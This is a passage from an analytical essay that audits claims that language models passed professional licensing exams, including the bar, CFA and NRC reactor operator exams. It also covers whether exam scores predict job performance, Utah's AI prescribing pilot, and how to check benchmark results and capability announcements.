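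Their top score of 79.1%, for o4-mini, also combines the prompting method that worked best on the multiple-choice questions with the one that worked best on the essays, which is a mild form of picking the best result. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.9% with the best method for each half and 69.2% with its weaker essay method throughout, so it passes either way.

Patel and colleagues used only o4-mini to mark the essays. They acknowledge that such judges tend to prefer longer answers, which may partly explain why Gemini 3.0 Pro's essay score rose from 86.6% to 92.0% when it showed its reasoning. But with 80.3% on the multiple-choice half, Gemini needed only about 46% on the essays to average 63%. GPT-4o overrated the Polish judgments by more than 50 points, but Shetty and colleagues' human check makes an error that large unlikely here.

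The abstract of Patel and colleagues' paper has a simpler mistake. It gives Gemini's record score of 97.6% as a Level II result, but the results table shows it was for Level I.

### Nuclear power: 14 real exam papers

*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) avoided several of these problems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactor operators in the US. Until 2021, candidates took its Generic Fundamentals Examination, which had 50 multiple-choice questions on physics, components and thermodynamics. The pass mark was 80%, with no rounding up. Candidates also had to pass a written exam about their own plant and an operating test, neither of which the study covers.

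Hwang and colleagues used all 14 exam papers from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021, seven for each of the two main reactor types. They tested Gemma 4 31B, an open model with 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because a power company could run it on its own computer. To improve it, they fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 3,577 questions from the NRC's question banks, with explanations by a stronger model. They also tried retrieval, in which software searched government handbooks for relevant passages and added them to the prompt.

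| Set-up | Correct answers | Papers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.9% | 0 of 14 |
| With retrieval | 62.3% | 0 of 14 |
| With fine-tuning | 75.6% | 4 of 14 |
| With both | 79.8% | 8 of 14 |

The last row shows the best of the eight set-ups that Hwang and colleagues tried. The other four set-ups that included fine-tuning each passed four or five papers. The researchers trained each version only once and accept that chance could explain differences of two or three points between versions.

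The original model's result is also odd, because it got 71% of the questions with figures right but only 47% of those without. Hwang and colleagues don't explain the gap. If something in the set-up lowered its score on the text questions, some of the gain from fine-tuning may have come from fixing that problem rather than from teaching the model reactor physics.

Hwang and colleagues score each exam paper separately because a candidate has to pass a single sitting. The results can differ from those based on a combined total. The best version got 80.2% of all the pressurised water reactor questions right, which would be a pass by one question, and 79.3% of the boiling water reactor questions, which would be a fail. Yet it passed five of the seven boiling water papers and only three of the seven pressurised water papers. A score of 68% on the 2015 boiling water paper pulled the boiling water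 total down.

They are right that a claim to have passed should rest on whole papers, but the count is weak evidence of which reactor type the model performs better on. A model with exactly an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would pass a 50-question paper about 58% of the time, or about eight papers out of 14. We would therefore expect about eight passes from a model right at the pass mark, and a split of five and three between reactor types could easily be luck.

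The contamination check was unusually careful. Most questions on each paper came from the public question banks, so Hwang and colleagues removed 711 matching questions from the fine-tuning data. They then looked for near-copies that this had missed and excluded 93 more exam questions with possible matches, which left the score at 79.8% and raised the number of passes to nine. They couldn't check Gemma's original training data, but its score of 52% before fine-tuning makes it unlikely that it had memorised these papers.

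### The uncorrected bar figure in 2026

Hwang and colleagues say in their introduction that GPT-4 passed the bar exam at about the 90th percentile of human test takers. They repeat the figure in their discussion, where it makes their own result look weak by comparison. They don't mention Martínez's correction, which was three years old by then.

They cite the 2024 journal version of Katz and colleagues' paper, whose main text no longer gives a percentile for the whole exam. They also say that Med-PaLM 2 approaches expert performance, but cite the paper about its predecessor. Eulerich and colleagues likewise repeated OpenAI's 10th and 90th percentiles to show how much GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5.

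Two papers are too few to establish how common the error is, but they show how it can persist. Neither OpenAI nor Katz and colleagues withdrew the figure, so a researcher who relies on the original announcement won't find a warning there.

### How the claims compare

The table adds the bar exam claim and Microsoft's USMLE test of GPT-4 for comparison.

| Claim | Question source | Pass mark | Human reference group | Grader | Contamination check | Funders or employers |
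|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam, GPT-4 | Published past questions | Official | February candidates, not named | Answer key; two authors for essays | OpenAI's text search | Casetext employed two of four authors |
| USMLE, GPT-4 | Official practice material | Rough 60% | None | Answer key | Asked model to complete questions | Microsoft and OpenAI |
| CPA, Bommarito and colleagues | Official sample; authors' own questions | None applied | None | Answer key | None, but one set was new | 273 Ventures, the authors' company |
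| Four accounting exams, Eulerich and colleagues | Exam-preparation materials | Official or estimated | None | Answer key | None in the methods | Four universities |
| CFA I–II, Callanan and colleagues | Mock exams | Estimated from candidates' reports | None | Answer key | Memorisation test | J.P. Morgan |
| CFA III, Shetty and colleagues | Commercial mock exam | Estimated, 63% or 65% | None | Answer key; GPT-4.1 and one expert | Relied on paywall | GoodFin and New York University |
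| CFA I–III, Patel and colleagues | Official and commercial mock exams | Estimated | None | Answer key; o4-mini | Relied on paywall and recent questions | Columbia University and a family fund |
| Reactor operator, Hwang and colleagues | Real past papers | Official 80% | None | Answer key | Removed matches and tested near-copies | NRC grants |

The most common weakness is the lack of human scores on the same questions. A claim that a model passed an exam doesn't need them, but several of these papers also compare models with professionals. Eulerich and colleagues concluded that AI performs as well as or better than many accounting professionals, and Patel and colleagues concluded that the models surpass the expertise required of junior and mid-level analysts. Neither study tested any accountants or analysts.

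Improvised pass marks are also common, affecting the medical, accounting and CFA claims. Funders or employers with a stake in the subject are common too. J.P. Morgan and GoodFin work in finance, and the NRC regulates the operators whose exam Hwang and colleagues used. These stakes don't seem to have made all the results flattering, since J.P. Morgan's researchers reported that ChatGPT failed, and Hwang and colleagues say their model doesn't reliably pass.

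The other weaknesses each affect only some of the exams. Only the bar claim relied on a misleading percentile, because the others didn't rank their models against human candidates. Doubtful essay marks affect only the bar exam and CFA Level III. Only the accounting study involved web search during the test, and only the reactor result changes its meaning when the exam papers are added together.

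## Does passing the exam show that a model can do the job?

A licensing board can't watch every candidate at work, so it tests a sample of the knowledge the work requires and treats a pass as a sign that the candidate will serve patients or clients competently. The strength of that evidence depends on the exam's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability people use it to judge.

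The trust also depends on who takes the exam. Suppose that 80% of the graduates who sit it are competent, and that 90% of the competent ones pass but only 30% of the others do. Then:

share of passers who are competent = (0.80 × 0.90) ÷ (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.30) ≈ 92%

Two of these numbers could be very different for language models. No medical school has watched a model examine patients for years, so a board has no reason to start from 80%. A model that can't do the job may also pass easily, if the exam mostly tests knowledge that a model can pick up from text. If the board started from 50%, and 85% of unfit models passed, only 51% of the models that passed would be competent, barely more than before the exam. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for models. Researchers have, however, studied how well exam scores predict how people do their jobs.

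### Doctors' scores and their patients

In research that USMLE cites, NBME compared the exam scores of more than 1,750 family physicians and general internists with the outcomes of nearly 200,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania. According to USMLE's *New Study* (2023), patients whose doctors had scored higher were less likely to die in hospital and had shorter stays.

The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a critique on a medical blog, points out that candidates' exam fees paid for the study and that nobody else has the scores needed to repeat it. The effects were also small. A doctor who scored one standard deviation higher discharged patients less than two hours sooner. The study also linked having a female doctor to 18% lower odds of death, compared with 5% for a higher score, which suggests that it had not fully separated doctors' ability from other differences among the doctors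 and their patients.

The blog mainly objects that teams treat hospital patients, so an outcome can't be credited to one doctor. That is a fair criticism of the measurement, but teamwork would normally make a real link between exam scores and patient outcomes harder to detect rather than create a false one. A more serious problem is that residency programmes, where new doctors train, use USMLE scores to choose applicants, so high scorers may do better later because they got better training.

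*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence from a different exam, for certification in internal medicine. The study covered 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors and 455,120 stays by their patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people. After adjustment for differences between hospitals, patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter. Since 3.5% of all patients died within that time, the difference is about three deaths per 1,000 stays.

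Gray and colleagues also looked at the ratings that residency programmes gave the same doctors at the end of training, and found no significant association with deaths or readmissions. The exam seems to capture something that matters to patients and that the ratings missed, so it would be wrong to dismiss it as a memory test and assume that supervisors' opinions are the real measure of a doctor.

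But every doctor in the study had finished residency, so the results can't show what the same score is worth without that training.

### Lawyers' scores and their conduct

The link between exam scores and job performance is harder to find for lawyers. In *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, Anderson and Muller (2019) collected the public records of 240,707 lawyers admitted in California between 1975 and 2016. They had no access to the lawyers' bar exam scores, so they estimated them indirectly. Lawyers with lower estimated scores were more likely to be disciplined or lose their licence, but Anderson and Muller call the predictive power modest and don't claim that low scores cause misconduct.

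Other researchers have compared lawyers who took the bar exam with lawyers who didn't have to. Under a rule called diploma privilege, graduates of certain law schools can join the profession without taking it. Four states abolished the privilege in the 1980s, and Rozema (2021), in *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?*, used the change to compare the two groups. They received public sanctions at similar rates for the first ten years of their careers. Small differences appeared after that, and larger but still modest ones after twenty years. Wisconsin kept the privilege, and Markovic (2022) found that its lawyers were publicly disciplined at the same rate however they had qualified. *Examining the California Cut Score* (2020), which compared up to 48 US jurisdictions, found no relationship between a higher pass mark and fewer complaints or disciplinary actions.

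Discipline is a crude measure of ability, though. In Anderson and Muller's data, 97.3% of lawyers had no public disciplinary record, and a lawyer can write poor contracts for decades without being disciplined.

A study in Nevada measured ability more directly by asking supervisors, colleagues and judges to rate newly admitted lawyers. Nevada Lawyer (2023) reports that the link between these ratings and MBE scores was "negligible, although positive". Scores on the written parts predicted the ratings no better overall, but they correlated modestly with judges' ratings.

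The Nevada researchers could rate only people who had been admitted, and leaving out those who failed weakens any correlation between scores and ability. If the correlation were 0.5 among all candidates and the bottom 31% failed, it would be about 0.37 among the rest. So the missing candidates can't explain a result close to zero, although unreliable ratings might explain some of it. The researchers weren't neutral either. One of them, David Faigman, works at UC Law SF, which describes him as a longtime critic of the exam's format, so his interest is opposite to NBME's.

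One likely reason for the weak link is that the exam leaves out much of the job. Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman, in *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing*, write that a two-day written exam can't test whether someone can counsel clients, investigate facts, research new issues or negotiate. Human candidates may learn these things in law school clinics, summer jobs and their first years under a senior lawyer, so the exam doesn't have to test everything.

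### Why the link may break for a model

Within days of GPT-4's release, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in AI Snake Oil, "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day." They argue that professional exams overemphasize subject knowledge and underemphasize practical skills, which are harder to test in a standard format. This imbalance does limited harm when testing people, who usually acquire both together, but it matters far more for language models because they are best at subject knowledge.

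They also argue that a model may get by with shallower reasoning than a person would need because, even if it has never seen a particular question, it has read many similar ones. Two bar exam questions resemble each other much more than either resembles a client's problem. A model could therefore do well on new exam questions and still struggle with, say, the consequences of a recent court decision about which little has been written. So they agree with the linguist Emily Bender that tests designed for people lack construct validity when a model takes them.

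The argument would hold even if no exam questions had leaked. The German results fit it to some extent, since the questions that students found hard were mostly not the ones that the models missed. If an exam is hard for students and models for different reasons, a student and a model with the same score may not have the same ability.

Martínez adds two objections specific to the bar exam. The UBE tests general legal principles that don't match the law of any one state, so a candidate can know them well and still not know the rule that decides a client's case. Newly qualified lawyers have the same gap, but they know to look up local law. He also suggests that GPT-4 in effect takes a closed-book exam with the book open, because it has stored so much text from its training. This comparison is only partly right, because GPT-4 misapplied the Rule Against Perpetuities in its essays, and a candidate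 with the book open could at least have checked the rule.

And since candidates have little reason to aim above a pass, even a correctly calculated percentile is a poor measure of legal skill.

### The opposite mistake

Even so, a model can't answer three quarters of the questions on a 200-question law exam without some broad command of the law, unless it has memorised the answers or found shortcuts on a very large scale. The evidence is against either of these explaining GPT-4's whole score. A pass rules out the view, which many people held in 2022, that the model only produces legal-sounding nonsense.

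Researchers can also understate what language systems can do, often because they want to push back against hype. Bowman (2021) documents this in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. One example is a 2017 paper in which adding a distracting sentence to a passage fooled reading-comprehension systems. The best system in that paper scored 39 out of 100 on one set of the altered passages. By 2019 a newer system scored 69 on the same set, but researchers kept citing the 2017 failures as a weakness of "current" systems. Bowman also sampled ten papers on the limitations of language models from a 2021 conference, and none had examined a model released after the summer of 2019.

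Narayanan and Kapoor's post has a small example of the same problem. They cited an MBA exam question that ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, got wrong after someone changed a few details. A reader replied that GPT-4 had answered it correctly every time. Narayanan and Kapoor also called the idea that ChatGPT could replace professionals "far-fetched", which was a reasonable judgement about the early 2023 model but doesn't show what later models can do.

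Bowman thinks understating what models can do causes practical harm. If a hospital manager has seen a system work well, and researchers insist that it understands nothing, the manager will probably stop listening to them, even when they warn about a real danger such as bias. Understatement also leaves people unprepared for more capable systems. Martínez worries instead that inflated scores will lead lawyers to rely on AI for work it does badly, and people without a lawyer to represent themselves with its help. Both are right, and the way to avoid both mistakes is to test current models on the work itself.

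### Medical advice and psychiatric interviews

The clearest test of whether a model's medical knowledge helps the people who use it is a University of Oxford study, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do, such as see a doctor or call an ambulance. They randomly assigned some people to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and told the rest to use any source they liked.

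| | Model alone | People using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than people without one on either question. The models had the knowledge, but it didn't reach the people using them, because those people didn't know which symptoms mattered and the models had to work with what they were told. Licensing exams don't test this exchange, because the examiner has already picked out the facts and written them down in order. The first row of the table is close to what an exam measures. Even without a person involved, the models were much worse at deciding what to do than at naming the condition.

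Bowman's warning applies to this trial too, since all three models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, but a higher exam score would be poor evidence that they do, because Bean and colleagues found that scores on medical question sets didn't predict how people would fare with a model. Tests with simulated patients didn't predict it either.

That last finding is a reason for some caution about *MentalHospital* (2026), which tested twelve models, eight expert clinicians and fourteen trainees in simulated psychiatric consultations. The strongest model built for medicine, Baichuan-M2, averaged 27 percentage points below the trainees and 37 below the experts across five objective measures. Ratings of the consultations were more mixed.

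| Rating | Experts | Best models |
|---|---|---|
| Professional interviewing | 4.25 | 3.72 |
| Quality of clinical notes | 4.01 | 3.89 |
| Appropriate treatment | 2.96 | 3.48 |
| Rigorous diagnosis | 2.54 | 3.14 |
| Expressed empathy | 1.22 | 2.16 |

Relative to the experts, the models did worst at interviewing, which means deciding what to ask next. No multiple-choice exam tests that. They did better than the experts at showing empathy in words, which many people would have expected to be their weak point. The table shows that the models have different strengths and weaknesses from humans, not that there are things only humans can do, and a single exam score doesn't show this difference. The 27-point gap is between the trainees and the best specialised medical model, so it may not be the gap to the best model of any kind.

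### Legal research and drafting

Lawyers have had AI tools with access to legal databases since 2023, and the makers promised that this access would largely stop the models from inventing cases. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested that claim in *Hallucination-Free?* and found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two biggest legal publishers, gave false or misleadingly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions. The researchers wrote many of the questions to be difficult, so a lawyer's ordinary searches might go wrong less often, and the tools have changed since. Still, with error rates this high, a lawyer has to check every answer. A bar exam score doesn't measure how often a tool makes such errors, and the multiple-choice half of the exam doesn't require candidates to cite anything.

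AI tools can be very useful when someone checks their output. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a tool that draws on legal sources. Both tools made the students considerably faster and improved the quality of much of their work. Students using o1-preview also handed in more invented material than those with no AI, while those using Vincent AI handed in about the same amount. Practising lawyers might gain less from the tools or catch more errors.

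Narayanan and Kapoor had asked for this kind of study, in which professionals do their own work with AI's help. It measures something different from the bar exam and more useful to a law firm, but it can't show that the tool would be safe if nobody read the result.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) comes closer to comparing models with professionals directly. Experienced practitioners in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and accountants, set tasks based on their own work. Other practitioners then compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert on just under half of the tasks. About three months later, OpenAI reported roughly 71% for its own GPT-5.2.

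OpenAI has an obvious interest in such results, although a competitor's model won the first round it published. The tasks represent professional work much better than exam questions do. But like the practical tasks on the bar exam, each came with complete instructions and the necessary files, so the model didn't have to find out what the client wanted or notice that a document was missing. The tasks therefore leave out the step at which the Oxford participants went wrong.

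Together these studies suggest that a lack of knowledge no longer holds models back in most professional work. Their weak points are getting facts from people, recognizing when a source is false, and deciding what to do under uncertainty, all of which professional exams test lightly or not at all.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which AI issues first-time prescriptions for acne. The company says this is the first such pilot that a US state regulator has authorised. An adult patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles with a phone, and within 10 to 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription (ABC News, *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah*, 2026). The pilot lasts a year and covers only mild to moderate acne, and severe or complex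 cases go to a human doctor (Sunil, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, 2026).

The checks loosen in three stages.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
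| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

To move up a stage, the company has to reach 95% agreement with the physicians, have no serious adverse events and get written approval from the state. An exam score isn't one of the listed conditions. The arrangement is closer to how a hospital supervises a new doctor, who does real work and gets more freedom as the supervisors gain confidence.

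The agreement target is reasonably strict. If physicians would really agree with only 90% of the app's prescriptions, the app would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100 by luck. But the physicians see the app's proposal before they judge it, and people often accept a reasonable suggestion that they wouldn't have made themselves. In a tougher check, some physicians would prescribe for the same patients without seeing the app's answer.

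The safety target is weaker because serious harm from acne cream is rare. If one patient in 1,000 suffered a serious event, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing none among 500 patients. Seeing no serious events in 500 patients would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly one in 170. In the third stage, physicians will see every reported side effect, but if the app mistakes another skin condition for acne and the patient doesn't complain, there is only a one in ten chance that anyone will look at the case.

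These limits are probably acceptable for mild acne, which is why the company chose that condition. The same numbers would not be nearly good enough for blood thinners or insulin.

Utah had already started a more ambitious pilot in January, in which the company Doctronic's AI renews routine prescriptions. Sunil reports that Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said it amounted to "giving something that is not human a medical license". Bressman and other experts want AI prescribing to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, but they don't necessarily oppose it. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board wrote with concerns about the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy*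 (2026) that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

Public Citizen describes the design accurately, but a pilot has to loosen supervision at some point to find out how a system performs with less of it. It matters more whether the evidence from each stage is strong enough to justify the next. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* that agreeing to relax the rules for a product does not amount to endorsing it. Bressman's remark is a little too strong, because a medical licence lets a doctor treat almost anything indefinitely, while Nolla Health's permission covers one condition for one year.

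### What each kind of result justifies

When people make claims about a model's professional ability, they are usually arguing for doing something with the model, and the riskier that action is, the stronger the evidence should be.

| Evidence | What it justifies |
|---|---|
| A pass on exam questions | Studying the model on realistic work |
| Good results on realistic work, and trials with the people who will use it | Use in which a qualified person checks each result |
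| Good results on real cases under supervision, in numbers large enough to detect the harms that matter | Unsupervised use for that task and those patients or clients |

GPT-4's bar result belongs in the first row whether it ranked at the 90th percentile or the 62nd. The correction made the score less impressive but didn't change what it could safely be used for. The legal trial supports supervised use of AI for the tasks tested. The Oxford trial is evidence against giving the public the three models it tested for medical decisions on the assumption that the models' knowledge will carry over to those decisions.

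Requiring thousands of monitored cases holds models to a higher standard than people. Nobody requires this of a new lawyer, and boards license doctors whose individual error rates they don't know. There are two good reasons for the difference. Boards have long experience of how people with a given training and score go on to perform, but very little experience with models. A fault in a widely used model can also affect everyone who relies on it before anyone notices, while a bad doctor harms only their own patients. To rule out a serious harm rate as high as one patient in 10,000, a regulator would need about 30,000 cases with no serious harm. A popular app could treat that many people in a few weeks, but it would be hard to find enough physicians to check the cases.

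## How should a capability announcement be audited?

Martínez posted his first correction about two months after GPT-4's release, when the claim that it scored in the 90th percentile had already spread through the legal press. He needed only public documents, a practice exam bought from an authorised reseller and access to the model. An auditor with the testers' files could have found most of the problems before the announcement.

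The table lists seven checks in the order an auditor would do them. The costs are rough estimates for a test like GPT-4's bar exam.

| Check | Past failure it would have caught | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the exact claim | Illinois Tech's press release, which mixed a multiple-choice percentage with a rank for the whole exam | An hour |
| Collect the questions, model version, prompts and every run | The first ChatGPT study on medical questions, whose totals did not add up | A day, if the testers kept records |
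| Rescore the answers | The MIT curriculum paper, in which GPT-4 marked its own work and retried its failures | About $300 |
| Have official graders mark the essays blind | GPT-4's bar essays, which two of the authors marked without a reported rubric | About $9,000 |
| Recompute the rank against a named group | The February chart behind the 90th percentile | An afternoon |
| Test the model on fresh questions | GPT-4's coding ability, which looked perfect on old easy problems and failed on new ones | Little money, but possibly months of negotiation |
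| Compare the wording with the evidence | Med-PaLM 2, which a later survey described as performing at "expert" level | An hour |

### Fixing the claim and collecting the records

The auditor needs one sentence, ideally written by the developer before the test, that names the model version, the exam, the pass mark and, if the claim includes a rank, the reference group. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this kind of planning preregistration. Evaluators agree on their experiments, and even draft the report, before they start work on the model. If OpenAI had drafted its claim in advance as "the top __% of July test takers", a February chart could not have supplied the number.

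The network, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, also wants evaluators to keep every prompt and reply. They should record the model version, the settings and the company that served the model, along with anything they tried and dropped. The company matters because two providers can get different results from nominally the same model, for instance if one compresses it to save money. Chatbot names are even less reliable than model names because, as *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* points out, the same name can refer to different underlying models over time.

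Katz and colleagues made their work easier to audit by putting their results online. Martínez could then test statistically whether his own runs differed from theirs, and he found no significant difference.

### Rescoring and error bars

Rerunning a multiple-choice exam is cheap. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it charged 3 cents per 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of input and 6 cents per 1,000 of output. If a question and its answer each take about 300 tokens, one run of 200 questions would cost $5.40, and the 50 runs that Martínez did would cost $270.

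The auditor should also read some of the replies. Reddy M and Karmakar report that DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of their general-knowledge questions right, barely better than guessing among four options. They also hid one word of each question and asked the models to fill it in. The other five models got at least half of the words exactly right, and DeepSeek-R1 got none. Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that it had memorised the questions in an unusual, "distributed" way. A simpler explanation is that their software misread its replies. The same model got 93% of the original medical questions right in Bedi and colleagues' study. Reading twenty replies would probably show which explanation is correct.

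A score also needs an error bar, and the right one depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarises a February 2026 report by the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. The first is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and the second is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test includes only a sample of those questions.

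Martínez gives GPT-4's multiple-choice score as 75.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.7% to 76.4%. The interval's width matches a calculation that treats 50 runs of 200 questions as 10,000 separate answers. That calculation is reasonable for estimating GPT-4's accuracy on this exam, but repeating the same questions adds little information about its accuracy on other exams. For a new set of 200 questions, the standard error is about three percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about six points either way.

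Six percentage points are worth about nine or ten scaled points. With the written score held at 140, GPT-4's total could be anywhere from about 288 to 308, or roughly the 57th to the 80th percentile of July takers. Human candidates' scores also vary with the questions they happen to get, so the 68th percentile is still a fair description of this one result, but it does not precisely measure how GPT-4 would rank on bar exams in general.

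NIST also recommends a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each system's ability. The model can narrow the interval, but it relies on more assumptions, which the tester has to state. It can also flag questions that look faulty, which would be useful for a dataset like MedQA.

### Regrading the essays

For the essays, the auditor should mix the model's answers with real candidates' papers and give them to official graders who don't know which are which. The Thai researchers did this with a mock exam. Suppose that each of the eight written questions has 30 human papers and three answers from the model, and that two graders spend ten minutes on each:

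8 questions × 33 papers × 2 graders × 10 minutes = 88 hours

At $100 an hour, that costs $8,800, mostly for the human papers. Graders can calibrate on some of these papers, and the full set provides the average and spread that the official scaling formula needs. The auditor could then calculate a properly scaled score to replace the 140 points that Katz and colleagues estimated by simple proportion.

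A language model could mark the essays for a few dollars, and the International Network accepts model graders if evaluators check them against human marks on a representative sample. For a bar exam, that sample would have to include the kinds of mistake that human and model graders mark differently, such as citing the wrong law, so the auditor would still have to pay for much of the human grading.

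### Testing for contamination

Outsiders can run some contamination checks at what Reddy M and Karmakar call "modest API costs". The pair searched the web for the openings of 513 questions from MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice questions. They flagged a question if the results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word phrases. They flagged 13.8% of the questions.

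Their missing-word test, together with a similar one that hid a wrong answer option, flagged 72.5%. They treat this as evidence of memorisation, assuming that a model that hadn't seen a question would almost never guess the word. But a missing word is often obvious from the rest of the sentence, especially to a model that knows the subject. They would need to run the same test on newly written questions to find out how often models succeed on questions they haven't seen. Their estimate that contamination adds about four points to scores is also weak, because they didn't measure the gain but calculated it by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and by a fixed 0.4.

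Testing the model on new questions is a better check, and the number needed depends on the claim. If the model gets 76% right, the difference between its scores on an old and a new exam, each with 200 questions, has a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points. An auditor could easily detect a drop of about 17 points, which would be enough to put GPT-4's pass in doubt. A much smaller drop could change its rank, and the auditor would need about 1,150 old questions and 1,150 new ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop. One new exam is therefore enough to check a comfortable pass, but not a percentile.

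The auditor also has to make sure that the new exam isn't simply harder, which an examining body can do with its usual scaling.

### Rewriting the bar exam sentence

OpenAI's announcement placed GPT-4's bar result "around the top 10% of test takers". The evidence supports this instead:

GPT-4 scored an estimated 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, which is about the 68th percentile of July candidates and enough to pass in every state that uses the test. Two of the testers graded the written half, and raising or lowering their marks by half a point out of six would put GPT-4 anywhere from the middle of that group of candidates to the top fifth.

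The word "estimated" is necessary because nobody scaled the written marks as the examiners would have. The claim that the model passed needs no further qualification, because only very large marking errors could change that result. The model's rank needs to be reported with its uncertainty and the group the model was compared with.

If there is room for only one clause, the developer should drop the rank and write "GPT-4 passes a simulated bar exam". This is less exciting but accurate, and rank does not affect whether someone gets a law licence. The full report should add that two of the four people who ran the test worked for a company selling a legal product built on GPT-4.

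### What current guidance requires

Several guides for developers and researchers have come out since the GPT-4 claim. In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a draft, AI 800-2, on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as voluntary and preliminary. The International Network's guidance, published in July, builds on AI 800-2.

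In medicine, Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) published TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for research papers that use language models. A separate guideline, CHART, covers studies of chatbots that give health advice.

| Guidance | What it asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI 800-2 draft | Clear objectives, documented settings, uncertainty estimates, shared data and qualified claims | Tests that people mark, such as bar essays |
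| International Network | Separate questions for tuning and final scores, complete logs, checks on AI judges | How to interpret results, and expert assessment of professional-level work |
| NIST's AI 800-3 report | A stated accuracy measure and stated statistical assumptions | How to turn accuracy into a pass or a rank |
| TRIPOD-LLM | 19 main items and 50 sub-items, from the title to the discussion | Any guarantee that a fully reported method is a good one |
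| CHART | Model identifiers, prompt development, reference standards, saved replies and potentially harmful answers | Licensing exams, since it covers health advice |

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* has 14 main items and 32 sub-items that apply to every study. Whether the rest apply depends on the study's design and task.

None of these would clearly have stopped the 90th-percentile claim. The closest is the draft's practice on qualified claims, which could have led an alert reviewer to ask which test takers OpenAI meant. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from the Box Commons, a small organisation, urges NIST to acknowledge the non-technical people who use evaluation results, for example in insurance or credentialing. This gap matters because most people who heard about GPT-4's bar result saw a headline and not a technical report.

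Some of the advice also needs adapting to exams. The International Network suggests tuning the prompts on 70% to 80% of the questions and keeping the rest for the final score, though it says these percentages are only a rule of thumb. On a 200-question bar exam, this split would leave about 50 questions for the final score, and a score of 76% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. For a licensing exam, it makes more sense to tune on one complete exam and report the score on another, as OpenAI did for most of its other tests.

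Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to have testers run every task several times, reword the instructions and report how results vary on each task. NIST's draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment draws on research by a team that includes Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics of OpenAI's contamination check. The team tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

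Researchers often ignore voluntary guidance. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight studies and found that none published its prompts in full, three gave no information on prompt design and only one cited a reporting guideline for language models. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to its 23 studies and found that many omitted details of the model and the prompts. *Performance of large language models in the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examinations* found that exam studies differ so much in their prompts, model versions and reporting of passes that they are hard to compare. Some of these studies were probably under way before the guidelines came out, so compliance may improve. Journals could speed this up by refusing to review papers that omit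 their prompts.

### Who should do the checking?

Each possible auditor has something the others lack.

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Secrecy of questions | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model and its training data | None | Poor, since it sees the questions | Ready at launch |
| Commercial partner | The model before release | Weak | Depends on the contract | Ready at launch |
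| Academics | Usually only the released model | Good, if they have no funding from the developer | Often rely on public questions | Months after launch |
| Examining body | Live or retired questions, official graders and candidates' scores | No stake in the model, but a stake in the exam's reputation | Good | Fast if it prepares in advance |
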